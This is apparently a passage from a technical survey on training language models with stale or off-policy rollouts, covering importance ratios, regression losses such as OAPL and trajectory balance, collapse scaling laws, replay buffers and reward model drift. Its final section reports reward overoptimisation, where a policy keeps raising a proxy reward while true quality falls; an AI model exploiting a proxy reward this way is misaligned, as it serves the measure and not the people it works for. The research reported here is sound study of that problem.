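The same method can do well in one paper and badly in another. VCPO matched synchronous training in its developers' test with data 128 updates old. In the group-mass experiments, where delays were only slightly longer, it scored 18 points below TIC-GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model. AReaL's decoupled PPO was the strongest baseline against COPC, but it was also one of the four methods that Zheng and colleagues tested on Llama, and most of the four broke down early. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that its own method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by 1.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base in the paper's most off-policy setting.

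Most of these papers use plain GRPO or PPO with a fixed clip as the baseline. This is a weak comparison because the clip is known to discard useful tokens when the data are old, so beating it by 10 or 20 points shows only that some correction for old data is better than none. A stronger baseline would be a simple cap or mask on whole answers, with the cap and learning rate tuned at the lag being tested. Huang and colleagues come closest to this, since they searched over the truncation and masking thresholds and also varied the learning rate.

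Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Huang and colleagues blame a few answers with enormous weights, while Zheng and colleagues blame clipping for discarding informative tokens. Tian and colleagues trace GRPO's failure on stale data to the later parts of answers with negative advantages, where the policy drifts because the learner keeps lowering their probability. They filter out those parts, which doesn't require statistics about the batch's weights. All three explanations could be true at different lags and for different models. Logging the weights, the clipped tokens and the sign of their advantages would make it possible to tell which one applies to a particular run.

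## Training on old rollouts without importance ratios

A team can train on old rollouts without reweighting them by choosing a loss whose minimum doesn't depend on which policy generated the answers. Such losses come from the KL-regularised objective, because its solution has a closed form.

### From the closed-form solution to a squared error

For a single prompt, the objective is

maximise E over π of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

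The reference policy π_ref can be any fixed policy, such as the starting model or the copy that generated the data. Now multiply each of its probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescale:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Solving this for π_ref and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL term is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy, and the objective there equals V* = β log Z. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

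r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = V*,

which is the same number for every answer. The learner can therefore look for π* by minimising

E over μ of (β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − V*))².

At π* the error is zero for every answer, so the behaviour policy μ affects only how much each answer counts in the loss. If μ covers every answer that π_ref can produce, π* is the only policy with zero loss.

The loss still contains a probability ratio, but inside a logarithm. If an answer has become 148 times as probable, exact importance weighting multiplies its gradient by 148, while the error in this loss changes by only 5β, because ln 148 ≈ 5. *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that the target r − V* also stays fixed as long as the reference policy does, whereas importance weights alone leave the advantages out of date.

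A prompt with three possible answers and β = 0.5 shows that the identity holds:

| Answer | π_ref | r | π_ref · e^(r/β) | π* | r − β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.353 | 0 + 0.342 = 0.342 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.274 | 0.5 − 0.158 = 0.342 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.373 | 1 − 0.658 = 0.342 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.983, and 0.5 × log 1.983 is 0.342, as expected. The average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.51. The optimum π* is the same whether the generator writes C 80% of the time or 1% of the time, but the learner would need far more answers at 1%.

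### OAPL: regression against a lagged generator

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, built a training method on this loss called OAPL (optimal advantage-based policy optimisation with lagged inference policy). It uses the generator's policy as the reference, so π_ref = μ. The generator keeps its weights for L updates and then receives the learner's. V* is unknown, so OAPL estimates it from the rewards of the G answers to a prompt:

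V̂ = β log((1/G) Σ e^(rᵢ/β)).

If 2 of 8 answers are right and β = 0.5, V̂ is 0.477. The loss moves the probability of each right answer towards 2.84 times its old value, and the probability of each wrong answer towards 0.39 times its old value. The average in V̂ estimates Z only if the answers came from the reference policy, so OAPL discards its stored rollouts whenever the generator gets new weights.

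Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with OAPL, refreshing the generator every 50 updates. They compared it with GRPO trained on data at most one update old, with importance weights for the gap between the engines. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems, whether scoring counted one attempt per problem or the best of 5 or 10. GRPO's answers lost most of their variety during training but OAPL's did not, which probably helped OAPL when several attempts counted. OAPL also learned steadily with the generator refreshed only every 100 updates.

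The programming test used much older data. Ritter and colleagues sampled 8 answers per prompt from a 14-billion-parameter model, dropped the prompts with no correct answer, and trained for one epoch of about 400 updates. They then generated a second dataset from 4,000 prompts and trained on it for four more epochs. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that another team had trained from the same initial model with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training answers and DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if each of DeepCoder's shorter early answers counts as half an answer.

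These are good results, but the comparisons change both the loss and the lag at once. Nobody ran GRPO on the 50-update-old mathematics data, so the tests don't show that a ratio-based method would have failed there. M2PO, which masks tokens by their ratios, did well on data 256 updates old. The reported scores are also favourable, since they are the peak accuracy in each mathematics run and the best of four checkpoints in the programming test.

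*KARL* (2026) applied OAPL to a search agent based on GLM 4.5 Air, a large mixture-of-experts model. Training was stable without importance weights, deletion of stale data or expert-choice replay. It took at most three rounds, each on a large new batch of rollouts, and the first round already improved the model noticeably. Generating in bulk also let several training runs with different settings share the same rollouts.

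### The baseline changes the target

In practice, Ritter and colleagues use one β to estimate V* and a much smaller one in the squared error. For mathematics, they tried 1 and 5 in the estimate and 0.01 and 0.001 in the error. With 2 of 8 answers right, a β of 1 gives V̂ = 0.357, fairly close to the mean reward of 0.25. A β of 0.01 in the error then gives each right answer a target log-ratio of 64. Right answers already make up about a quarter of the output, so they cannot all become e⁶⁴ times as probable. The learner could reach such targets only by memorising the sampled answers, so the closed-form solution no longer describes the target of training.

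Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, worked out what it does aim at. Expanding the square shows that minimising the loss is the same as maximising the average of

A log π(y) − (β/2) (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))²,

where A is the reward minus a baseline. This is REINFORCE on old data with a penalty for moving away from the generator. A 2025 loss from the Kimi team has the same form, as Yao and colleagues describe in their paper on group-relative REINFORCE, with the group's mean reward as the baseline.

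Unlike in on-policy REINFORCE, the choice of baseline here changes the optimum. If ρ = π/π_ref, the optimum satisfies

log ρ(y) + τ ρ(y) = A(y)/β,

where τ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If τ is zero, ρ = e^(A/β), which is the exponential solution. If τ is positive, ρ grows only about linearly for large advantages, so a few lucky answers can't take over the policy. A negative τ makes the target more extreme than e^(A/β) and very sensitive to errors in A.

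Sakhi and colleagues prove that estimating V* from a finite group with a single β generally makes τ negative. A larger β in the estimate moves the baseline towards the mean reward and τ back towards positive values, which explains why OAPL needs two values of β. They propose the advantage r − r̄ + β instead, where r̄ is the group's mean reward, because it guarantees that τ is at least 1.

They compared the two advantages on Qwen3-8B with 4 answers per prompt. At a lag of 32 updates, OAPL collapsed when β was small, while their version improved steadily with β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Their version was also more stable at lags of 128 and 256. But they gave OAPL one shared β, which they predict from their analysis will be fragile. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the textbook form of the loss than against the method Ritter and colleagues ran.

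### Trajectory balance with replay

OAPL can't mix answers from different generators, but a loss called trajectory balance can. It comes from work on GFlowNets, models that learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a score. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, applied it to language models. For each answer the loss is

(log Ẑ + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β)²,

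the earlier squared error divided by β². The reference is the starting model. The estimate of log Z is the group's average of r/β − log(π/π_ref), so the loss is simply the variance of that quantity within the group. At π* the quantity is the same for every answer, wherever the answers came from, and the learner can therefore replay old ones.

In this system, most GPUs generate answers for a shared buffer while one trains the model. The two sides exchange weights and data every k updates. For each prompt, the trainer uses answers from the latest exchange with probability m. Otherwise it samples from the whole buffer, for example by favoring answers with high rewards.

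On grade-school mathematics, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 54.6%, averaged over three runs of 82 minutes on four GPUs. VinePPO, a PPO variant and the only baseline with similar accuracy, took almost 50 times as long by the paper's estimate. On summarisation with a 410-million-parameter model, the method and PPO both had win rates of 86%, measured with a larger reward model, and RLOO, a REINFORCE variant, had 82%. The baseline scores came from earlier papers. The later conference version by Bartoldson and colleagues extends the tests to models of up to 7 billion parameters and reports gains over Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant.

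The method clearly tolerates some old answers, but the reported runs don't support training mainly on them. For mathematics, m was 0.95 and k was 2, so the trainer took answers at most 3 updates old for at least 95% of prompts. Exchanging weights every 4 updates made training unstable until Bartoldson and colleagues raised the final β from 0.004 to 0.005. For summarisation, win rates were 80% at m = 0.6 and 82% at m = 0.5, but 67% at m = 0.4.

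Another drawback is that the gradient varies a lot between samples, because the loss treats each answer as a whole. They used 20 answers per prompt to average out this variation.

### Group-relative REINFORCE as one step of the same fit

Up to a constant factor, the variance within a group equals the sum of squared differences between pairs of answers. That is the loss behind the derivation of group-relative REINFORCE by Yao and colleagues, with the current policy as the reference. All three methods therefore fit the same identity:

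| Method | Reference policy | Estimated from the group | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAPL | The generator, reset every L updates | β log of the mean of e^(r/β) | The reference policy only |
| Trajectory balance | The starting model | Mean of r/β − log(π/π_ref) | Any policy with enough overlap |
| Group-relative REINFORCE | The current policy, reset at every step | Mean reward | Any policy, but without a guarantee of reaching the optimum |

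If the reference is reset at every step, the penalty never takes effect and the policy can drift freely on old data. In the three-action example of Yao and colleagues, the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the generator chooses the actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. Each update raises the second action's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.132, and the third's in proportion to 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.042. If the data never change, the policy ends up always choosing the second action, although the third has a higher reward.

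Clipping limits this drift. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and refreshed the generator every 20 updates. Plain REINFORCE collapsed, but adding PPO's clip made it stable. Also multiplying the gradient by the importance ratio made almost no difference. Raising the clip margins from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without making it unstable. The learner still has to compute the ratio to decide which tokens to clip, so the result shows only that multiplying by it was unnecessary at a fairly modest lag.

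### Treating good and bad answers differently

When training on old rollouts, the learner may keep suppressing a wrong answer that the policy no longer produces, because the answer's log-probability has no lower bound. Raising the probability of a right answer is limited because it can't exceed 1. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) limits the suppression with capped weights that shrink as a wrong answer becomes less probable.

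Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), from Meta, lowers the baseline by a constant instead, so right answers count more and wrong ones less. Yao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a term that imitates the old policy. In their three-action example, lowering the baseline by 0.6 puts it at −0.02, below every reward. The policy then settles at probabilities of 0.01, 0.82 and 0.17. It no longer collapses onto the second action, but still prefers it because the old policy did.

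They also tested two changes to the data. One drops wrong answers at random until they no longer outnumber the right ones in a group. The other weights each answer by e^A. On grade-school mathematics, both did about as well as the wider clip. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, weighting by e^A gave higher rewards than GRPO at a similar KL distance from the starting model.

### Does training need on-policy data?

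Ritter and colleagues' runs support the claim that the generator doesn't need new weights after every update, which is narrower than their conclusion that on-policy data are unnecessary. Even the programming run generated fresh data once, and Yao and colleagues found a trade-off between speed and stability when they trained only on answers from the initial model.

Even when a loss has the right optimum, training may not find it. Suppose that answer C in the first example never appears in a large sample from the reference policy, and that A and B appear in their usual ratio of 7 to 2. OAPL's estimate of V* falls from 0.342 to 0.162. A perfect fit then gives A a probability of 0.507 and B 0.393, which leaves C at its starting probability of 0.1. Trajectory balance doesn't constrain C at all, because any policy with the right ratio of A to B has zero loss. Real prompts have far more possible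 answers than any sample can contain, so the result depends on how well the model generalises from the ones it saw.

In practice, the result depends on μ even when the data have no gaps in coverage. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers and usually can't fit every target at once, so the compromise depends on which answers are most common in the data.

The reference policy also limits how much one round can change the model. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β), or 7.4 if β = 0.5. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would reach 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three, provided each round starts from the newest policy. A smaller β allows larger changes but bases them on the same few samples, and OAPL with a single β collapsed at these smaller values. If no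 sampled answer is right, V̂ and every target are zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt at any β.

### When to choose it over reweighting

A regression loss works better when rollouts take a lot of compute and the team wants to generate them in bulk, reuse them for hundreds of updates or share them between runs. It also suits long answers, whose exact importance weights are too noisy to use. The starting model must already solve a reasonable share of the prompts. If the generator is the reference, the system must also save the generator's log-probabilities. OAPL suits data from one generator at a time, and trajectory balance suits a mixed buffer. With either method, the team should test β at the lag it plans to use.

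If the data are only a few updates old, capped importance weights are usually simpler. They fit into an existing PPO or GRPO system and stay closer to the gradient of the average reward. For prompts that the model almost never solves, neither approach helps much until some policy produces a right answer.

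## Deciding how stale the data may be

Whichever loss a team uses, it has to decide how many updates old a rollout may be when the model trains on it. The team can test this by repeating the same training run at several lags and comparing the results. Such experiments consistently show that a small lag does little harm and a large enough one does a lot. But the lag at which the harm begins ranges from a few updates to more than a hundred, depending on the learning rate, the loss and the model.

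### Fully online against fully offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two extremes in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The online runs generated new pairs of answers from the current policy at every step, and the offline runs used a fixed set. Both used the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges.

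Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because the runs moved away from it at different speeds. On four public datasets, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. It did so even though the offline runs had the advantage of a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting throughout.

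They then saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. A little shuffling made no difference, but substantial shuffling lowered performance. So the answers can be slightly stale, but they need to come from a policy close to the learner's current one.

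A full shuffle displaces the data by a very large amount, moving each of 4,000 batches about 1,300 steps from its place on average. Half of the moved batches arrive early, from policies that the learner hasn't reached yet, so only the other half are stale.

### From 1 to 64 updates per batch

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the range in between by training a 410-million-parameter model for 256 updates to summarise Reddit posts. They varied N, the number of updates per generated batch, from 1 to 64. With N = 64, the generator produced new summaries only four times. They compared the summaries with human-written ones using a larger reward model that the policy was never trained against.

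PPO's win rate was highest at N = 1, slightly lower at N = 2, and fell further as N grew. Runs at every N lay on the same curve of win rate against KL from the starting model, but the runs with staler data had not moved as far along it. In this experiment, stale data mainly slowed learning, which suggests that a longer run could recover much of the loss.

Online DPO tolerated the most staleness and was the only loss that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. It samples two summaries per prompt, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and trains on the pair. The contrast between the better and the worse summary probably matters. Sampling two summaries doesn't seem to explain the result by itself, because fine-tuning on the better of two was less robust to stale data.

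Larger policies were also more robust to old data. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at N = 64 ended close to the best result, while the 410-million-parameter model was far from it at N = 16. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but didn't make the policy more robust to old data. Tang and colleagues had found that larger policies don't close the gap between online and offline training. The two findings about policy size are compatible if a larger policy helps with data that are tens of updates old but can't replace new data altogether.

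In full asynchronous runs, the learner trained on the previous round's answers. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached a win rate of 57.2% with both synchronous and asynchronous training, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% asynchronously and 52.2% synchronously. The asynchronous run took 129 minutes instead of 218, which is 41% less time, or a 68% increase in speed.

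Two methods of gaining more speed left the policy further from the starting model for the same win rate. When generation was the bottleneck, training two or three times on each batch raised the win rate for a given number of samples in the smaller models. When training was the bottleneck, generating four summaries and using only the best and the worst made training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version.

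### Lag and learning rate together

Stale data can also make training collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate η together with the synchronisation interval S, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. The experiments trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without additional correction for old data. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed.

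| | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| S = 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| S = 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

S × η is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ in every stable run in the table and at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ in every run that collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S. In the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η, regardless of S.

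Their explanation starts from the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each gradient so that one update moves a typical weight by an amount that depends mainly on η. After k updates without a refresh, the learner is at most about kη away from the generator, and the resulting error in the gradient is at most proportional to that distance. If this product of lag and learning rate is small, the error is small compared with the noise. If it is large, the error can push the weights further in the direction they are already moving, and the drift sustains itself. Each update then moves the weights a distance nearly proportional to η, so they leave the region where the training objective is reliable once η times the number of updates reaches a fixed value.

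Song and colleagues prove the error bound under smoothness conditions. The self-sustaining drift is a model that assumes the direction of drift stays the same after each refresh, and this assumption doesn't follow from the bound.

The collapse times are also less exact than they look. Each one is the time of the first refreshed generator that fails, so with S = 32, runs that break down at update 5 and update 30 both get a time of 32. Most settings had only one run, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 gave identical times. Qwen3-8B, tested only at S = 16, lasted twice as long at the same learning rate, so each model needs its own measurement.

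Suppose a team finds that training with S = 8 is stable up to a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ but collapses after 64 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁶. The stable product is 8 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. At S = 32, the rule predicts that the largest stable learning rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / 32 = 10⁻⁶. (The theory uses the average lag, (S − 1)/2, which gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.)

If the team only halves the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the product is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in the run that failed. That run reached a total of 64 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.12 × 10⁻⁴, so the new one should collapse after about 256 updates. A trial of 200 updates would look healthy and miss the collapse. Some of the unstable runs that Song and colleagues trained improved on both training and validation problems before they collapsed.

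Lowering the learning rate also slows training. If progress per update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, moving from S = 8 to S = 32 with the learning rate at the stability limit is worthwhile only if each update becomes at least four times as fast. Extra lag does little harm only while the limit stays above the learning rate the team would have used anyway.

### How far a correction moves the limit

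These laws describe GRPO without a correction for lag. Other methods, such as M2PO, VCPO and OAPL, have trained well at lags of about 100 updates or more. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces a method without importance weights and tests it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model at refresh intervals from 8 to 128. Accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% with the same settings at every interval.

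*GAC* (2026) tests lags from 4 to 32 updates. Plain GRPO got worse as the lag grew and collapsed at 32, while the paper's own method, which controls the alignment of gradients, stayed stable. On Qwen3-8B at a lag of 16, the paper's method scored 53.7% on average, against 53.8% for synchronous training. Other off-policy methods, including M2PO, fell short of synchronous training, by 4 to 5 points on this model. In its developers' own tests, however, M2PO roughly matched training on fresh data at a lag of 256. A lag limit from one paper is therefore an unreliable guide for another team's run, even with the same method.

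### How much speed more lag buys

The first step of lag usually gives most of the speedup. Suppose generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, on separate GPUs. A step takes 100 seconds if the two take turns, but only 60 if the generator works one batch ahead. With the generator ten batches ahead, a step still takes 60 seconds on average, because generation remains the bottleneck. Lag beyond the first step can only smooth out differences between slow and fast batches.

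Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, describe a lag of one version as the common conservative choice. It leaves little room to hide very long answers, but the benefit of more lag diminishes quickly. They express the trade-off as a product:

training performance = samples processed per hour × improvement per sample.

If a change lets training process 5% more samples but the model learns 10% less from each one, the model learns 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as much overall, a loss of 5.5%.

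A strict age limit can also waste rollouts. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 updates in a related kind of training, where the model learns from a teacher version of itself. With a limit of 4, the learner rejected about a third of the rollouts it took from the queue, and those it accepted were still 3.79 updates old on average, so the system was producing data near or beyond the limit most of the time. In such a case, the short queue and modest generation capacity that Dong and colleagues recommend would waste less work.

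### What open-model reports disclose

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe short lags. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model from Nvidia, describes a one-step lag in every reinforcement learning stage. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending new weights every two updates. The training setup also had a limit on staleness, but no run reached it because of the balance between training and generation GPUs.

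| Report | Rule on age or refreshes | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| *INTELLECT-3*, December 2025 | Discards rollouts that span more than a set number of policies | New weights arrive in the middle of answers |
| *Olmo 3*, December 2025 | New weights after each training step | Generation continues with the old cache |
| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | New weights every K updates | Limits on each token's importance ratio, above and below |
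| *Nemotron 3 Super*, April 2026 | One step | New weights arrive in the middle of answers, and the old cache stays |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, May 2026 | New weights every 2 updates | The cache resets at each refresh |
| *Motif 3*, August 2026 | At most one update, older rollouts discarded | Token weights truncated to between 0.2 and 5 |

These lags are far below the 64 to 256 updates that some research papers reach, but that doesn't show that longer lags would have failed. A developer with one large run has good reason to avoid risk, especially if the first step of lag already brings most of the speedup. Reports also seldom describe the settings that developers rejected.

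### Reusing rollouts on purpose

A team can also accept older data to generate less. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, presented at ICML 2026, finds that training only on fresh data is suboptimal when generation takes a lot of compute. The study used a buffer that discards its oldest rollouts when full. The learner samples from the buffer at random without removing rollouts, so it may use a rollout several times or not at all.

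The best design balances the computation needed for generation against two kinds of harm. Older rollouts give noisier gradients, and repeated ones make the data less diverse. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a set of notes on the study, gives the formula for the best number of uses per rollout,

y = √(μ / (ρ + 1/x)),

where μ is the cost of generating a rollout divided by the cost of training on it, x is the size of the buffer in updates' worth of new rollouts, and ρ measures how correlated the stored rollouts are. If generation takes 80% of the computation without reuse, μ is 4. With x = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the best y is √(4/0.4), or about 3.2. For the same buffer, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy bound is proportional to (μ + y)(1/y + 1/x + ρ), which is 7.0 with one use per rollout and 5.1 with 3.2 uses. If μ were only 0.4, one use would be best.

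In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached the same accuracy on mathematics problems with up to 40% less compute. The model learned slightly less from each update, but each update required less generation. Larger buffers made learning slower and more stable, and replay helped preserve the variety of the model's answers.

Tian and colleagues, who built ReFlow, found that simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's samples slowed learning and lowered the final score. ReFlow instead adjusts the mixture of new and replayed samples at each step and moves GPUs between generation and training as the workload changes. It processed up to 2.06 times as many samples as other systems, with comparable or better model performance.

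Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of building a batch in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. One keeps all the fresh rollouts and adds half as many old ones. The other draws a batch of the same size from a pool of fresh and old rollouts, so old ones can displace fresh ones. Both delete rollouts older than 10 updates, the limit that worked best in their tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

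With a 4-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO averaged 27.8% on five mathematics benchmarks. Drawing uniformly from the pool gave 26.9%, while keeping the fresh rollouts and favouring old ones with large advantages gave 29.4%. That last score varied by more than 2 points between runs, so the gain over plain GRPO is uncertain. This second method generates as many new rollouts as plain GRPO and trains on more data, so any improvement in accuracy requires extra computation.

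An age limit controls staleness more directly than a limit on the buffer's size. Yoo and colleagues store only groups with mixed rewards, and the share they drop changes with the model and during training. A buffer of 10,000 rollouts covers the last 10 updates if each update adds 1,000 rollouts after filtering, but the last 20 if each adds 500.

Some methods limit staleness gradually. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a stored rollout's priority decay exponentially with age, because a score assigned at collection becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) replays recent groups of answers and reports that deliberately choosing staler ones lowered performance.

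### Faults that look like the effects of staleness

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, October 2026) describes how mistakes in an experimental setup changed the ranking of methods. Pan compared self-anchored normalisation (SAN), which doesn't need the generator's probabilities, with PPO clipping and truncated importance weights. SAN and its variants came out ahead in both the veRL library and a small single-GPU trainer, but a line-by-line review then found four faults in the setup.

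| Fault | What the logs showed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's ratio compared the learner with itself | A clip fraction of exactly zero | The baseline had no correction for old data |
| The data seed never reached the runs with truncated weights | Three runs with different labels and results | All three used the same data order |
| The replay queue returned its first batch for 33 updates | The intended data age | The reward with truncated weights fell to zero |
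| Two loss formulas differed from their descriptions | Normal training | Comparisons between SAN variants mixed two changes |

With a refresh every 96 updates, the supposed PPO baseline ended at 10–28% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while a SAN variant ended at 75–77%. Truncated weights, which used the generator's recorded probabilities, reached 76–79% in the same setting. In the small trainer, training with truncated weights improved steadily at the same data age once new batches replaced the repeated first batch. SAN still led there by 7 to 10 points, so not every difference was an artefact. But a team that trusted the first results could have concluded that truncated weights fail at a lag of 32 and set a needlessly strict limit on data age.

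The uncorrected runs also show that the constants of the collapse laws don't transfer between setups. With a refresh every 96 updates, Pan's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave an S × η of 1.92 × 10⁻⁴, 60 times the smallest unstable value in the Llama experiments. The Llama constant predicts collapse after 16 updates, but Pan's runs lasted about 80. With a refresh every 64 updates, all three uncorrected runs completed 100 updates without collapsing.

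### A procedure for choosing the lag

1. **Fix the budget.** Choose a number of GPU-hours and a held-out test, and compare the scores that different settings reach within that budget. Comparing runs after the same number of updates favours fresh data, because it ignores the time that asynchronous training saves.

2. **Check the setup before comparing anything.** A clip fraction of exactly zero on old data is a warning sign that PPO's ratio doesn't use the generator's recorded probabilities. Print the full configuration of each run, count the distinct batches and test the code for each loss against its formula on a fixed input. Run the baseline at several lags to find where it normally starts to fail, and compare methods seed by seed.

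3. **Sweep lag and learning rate together.** A coarse grid is enough at first. Three refresh intervals, such as 2, 8 and 32, and three learning rates a factor of four apart make nine runs. Use the same correction, batch size and optimiser as in the real run. Let a few unstable runs continue until they collapse, and multiply each collapse time by its learning rate.

4. **Choose the smallest lag that keeps the hardware busy.** Then set the learning rate clearly below the stability limit at that lag, since a coarse grid locates the limit only roughly. If replay is an option, test it within the same budget and keep fresh rollouts in every batch.

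5. **Test for late collapse.** Continue the chosen setting well past the predicted collapse time. In the worked example, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gives a predicted time of 512 updates, so a test of about 1,000 would be reasonable. Song and colleagues ran four settings just below the limit for about 1,400 updates, more than twice the predicted times, and none collapsed.

6. **Keep watching during the real run.** Save checkpoints often enough to go back to one from before a collapse. Don't rely on a single warning signal. Song and colleagues tracked the similarity between successive gradients, and near the stability limit it stayed low until shortly before the reward fell. Repeat at least part of the sweep after changing the model, the loss or the typical length of answers.

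## Keeping the reward model valid as the policy changes

A run can keep its rollouts fresh and still use an old reward model. Developers typically train the reward model on comparisons between the initial policy's answers and then freeze it. At update 1,000, the rollouts may be 4 updates old while the answers used to train the reward model are 1,000 updates old. By then the policy may write answers unlike any that annotators compared, in which case the reward model has to extrapolate.

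### Why more of the old data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a large set of comparisons doesn't keep a reward model valid as the policy changes if the model can't express people's true preferences exactly. With unlimited comparisons between policy 1's answers, training finds the parameters that best predict people's choices between those answers, but these may not be the parameters that best predict choices between policy 20's answers. Because the model can't fit every preference, training leaves errors on answers that are rare in the training data, and those may be the answers that policy 20 writes most often.

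Suppose people's true reward for an answer of L hundred words is −(L − 3)², so 300 words is ideal, but the reward model can only learn a score of the form cL. In 99% of policy 1's comparisons, the answers have 100 and 200 words, and in the other 1% they have 400 and 500. People prefer the longer answer in 95% of the short pairs and 5% of the long ones, which is 94% overall. Training therefore settles on c = 2.8, and more comparisons from policy 1 would not change that. If 99% of policy 20's comparisons are long pairs and 1% are short, the best c for its answers is −2.8. The old reward model still gives longer answers higher scores, although people would nearly always choose the shorter one.

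The error carries over to the policy gradient, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and rollouts. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

A reward model with billions of parameters is far less restricted, so this argument probably explains only part of what goes wrong in practice. A flexible model can also extrapolate badly because its data are limited, in which case more comparisons would help.

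### How overoptimisation grows with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken many human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a frozen proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

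With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

gold(d) = d (α − γ log d),

where α and γ are constants fitted to each proxy, and the initial policy scores zero. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/γ − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/γ). In terms of KL, the policy therefore loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, whatever the constants. With α = 1 and γ = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL is 20, and is back to zero at a KL of 148.

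Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy extends the pattern to lengths where it no longer holds. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise of equal variance, choosing answers that score 1 point higher on the proxy still raises the gold score by half a point on average.

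More comparisons from the initial policy gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, so limited data caused a good part of the error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as that of the smaller one.

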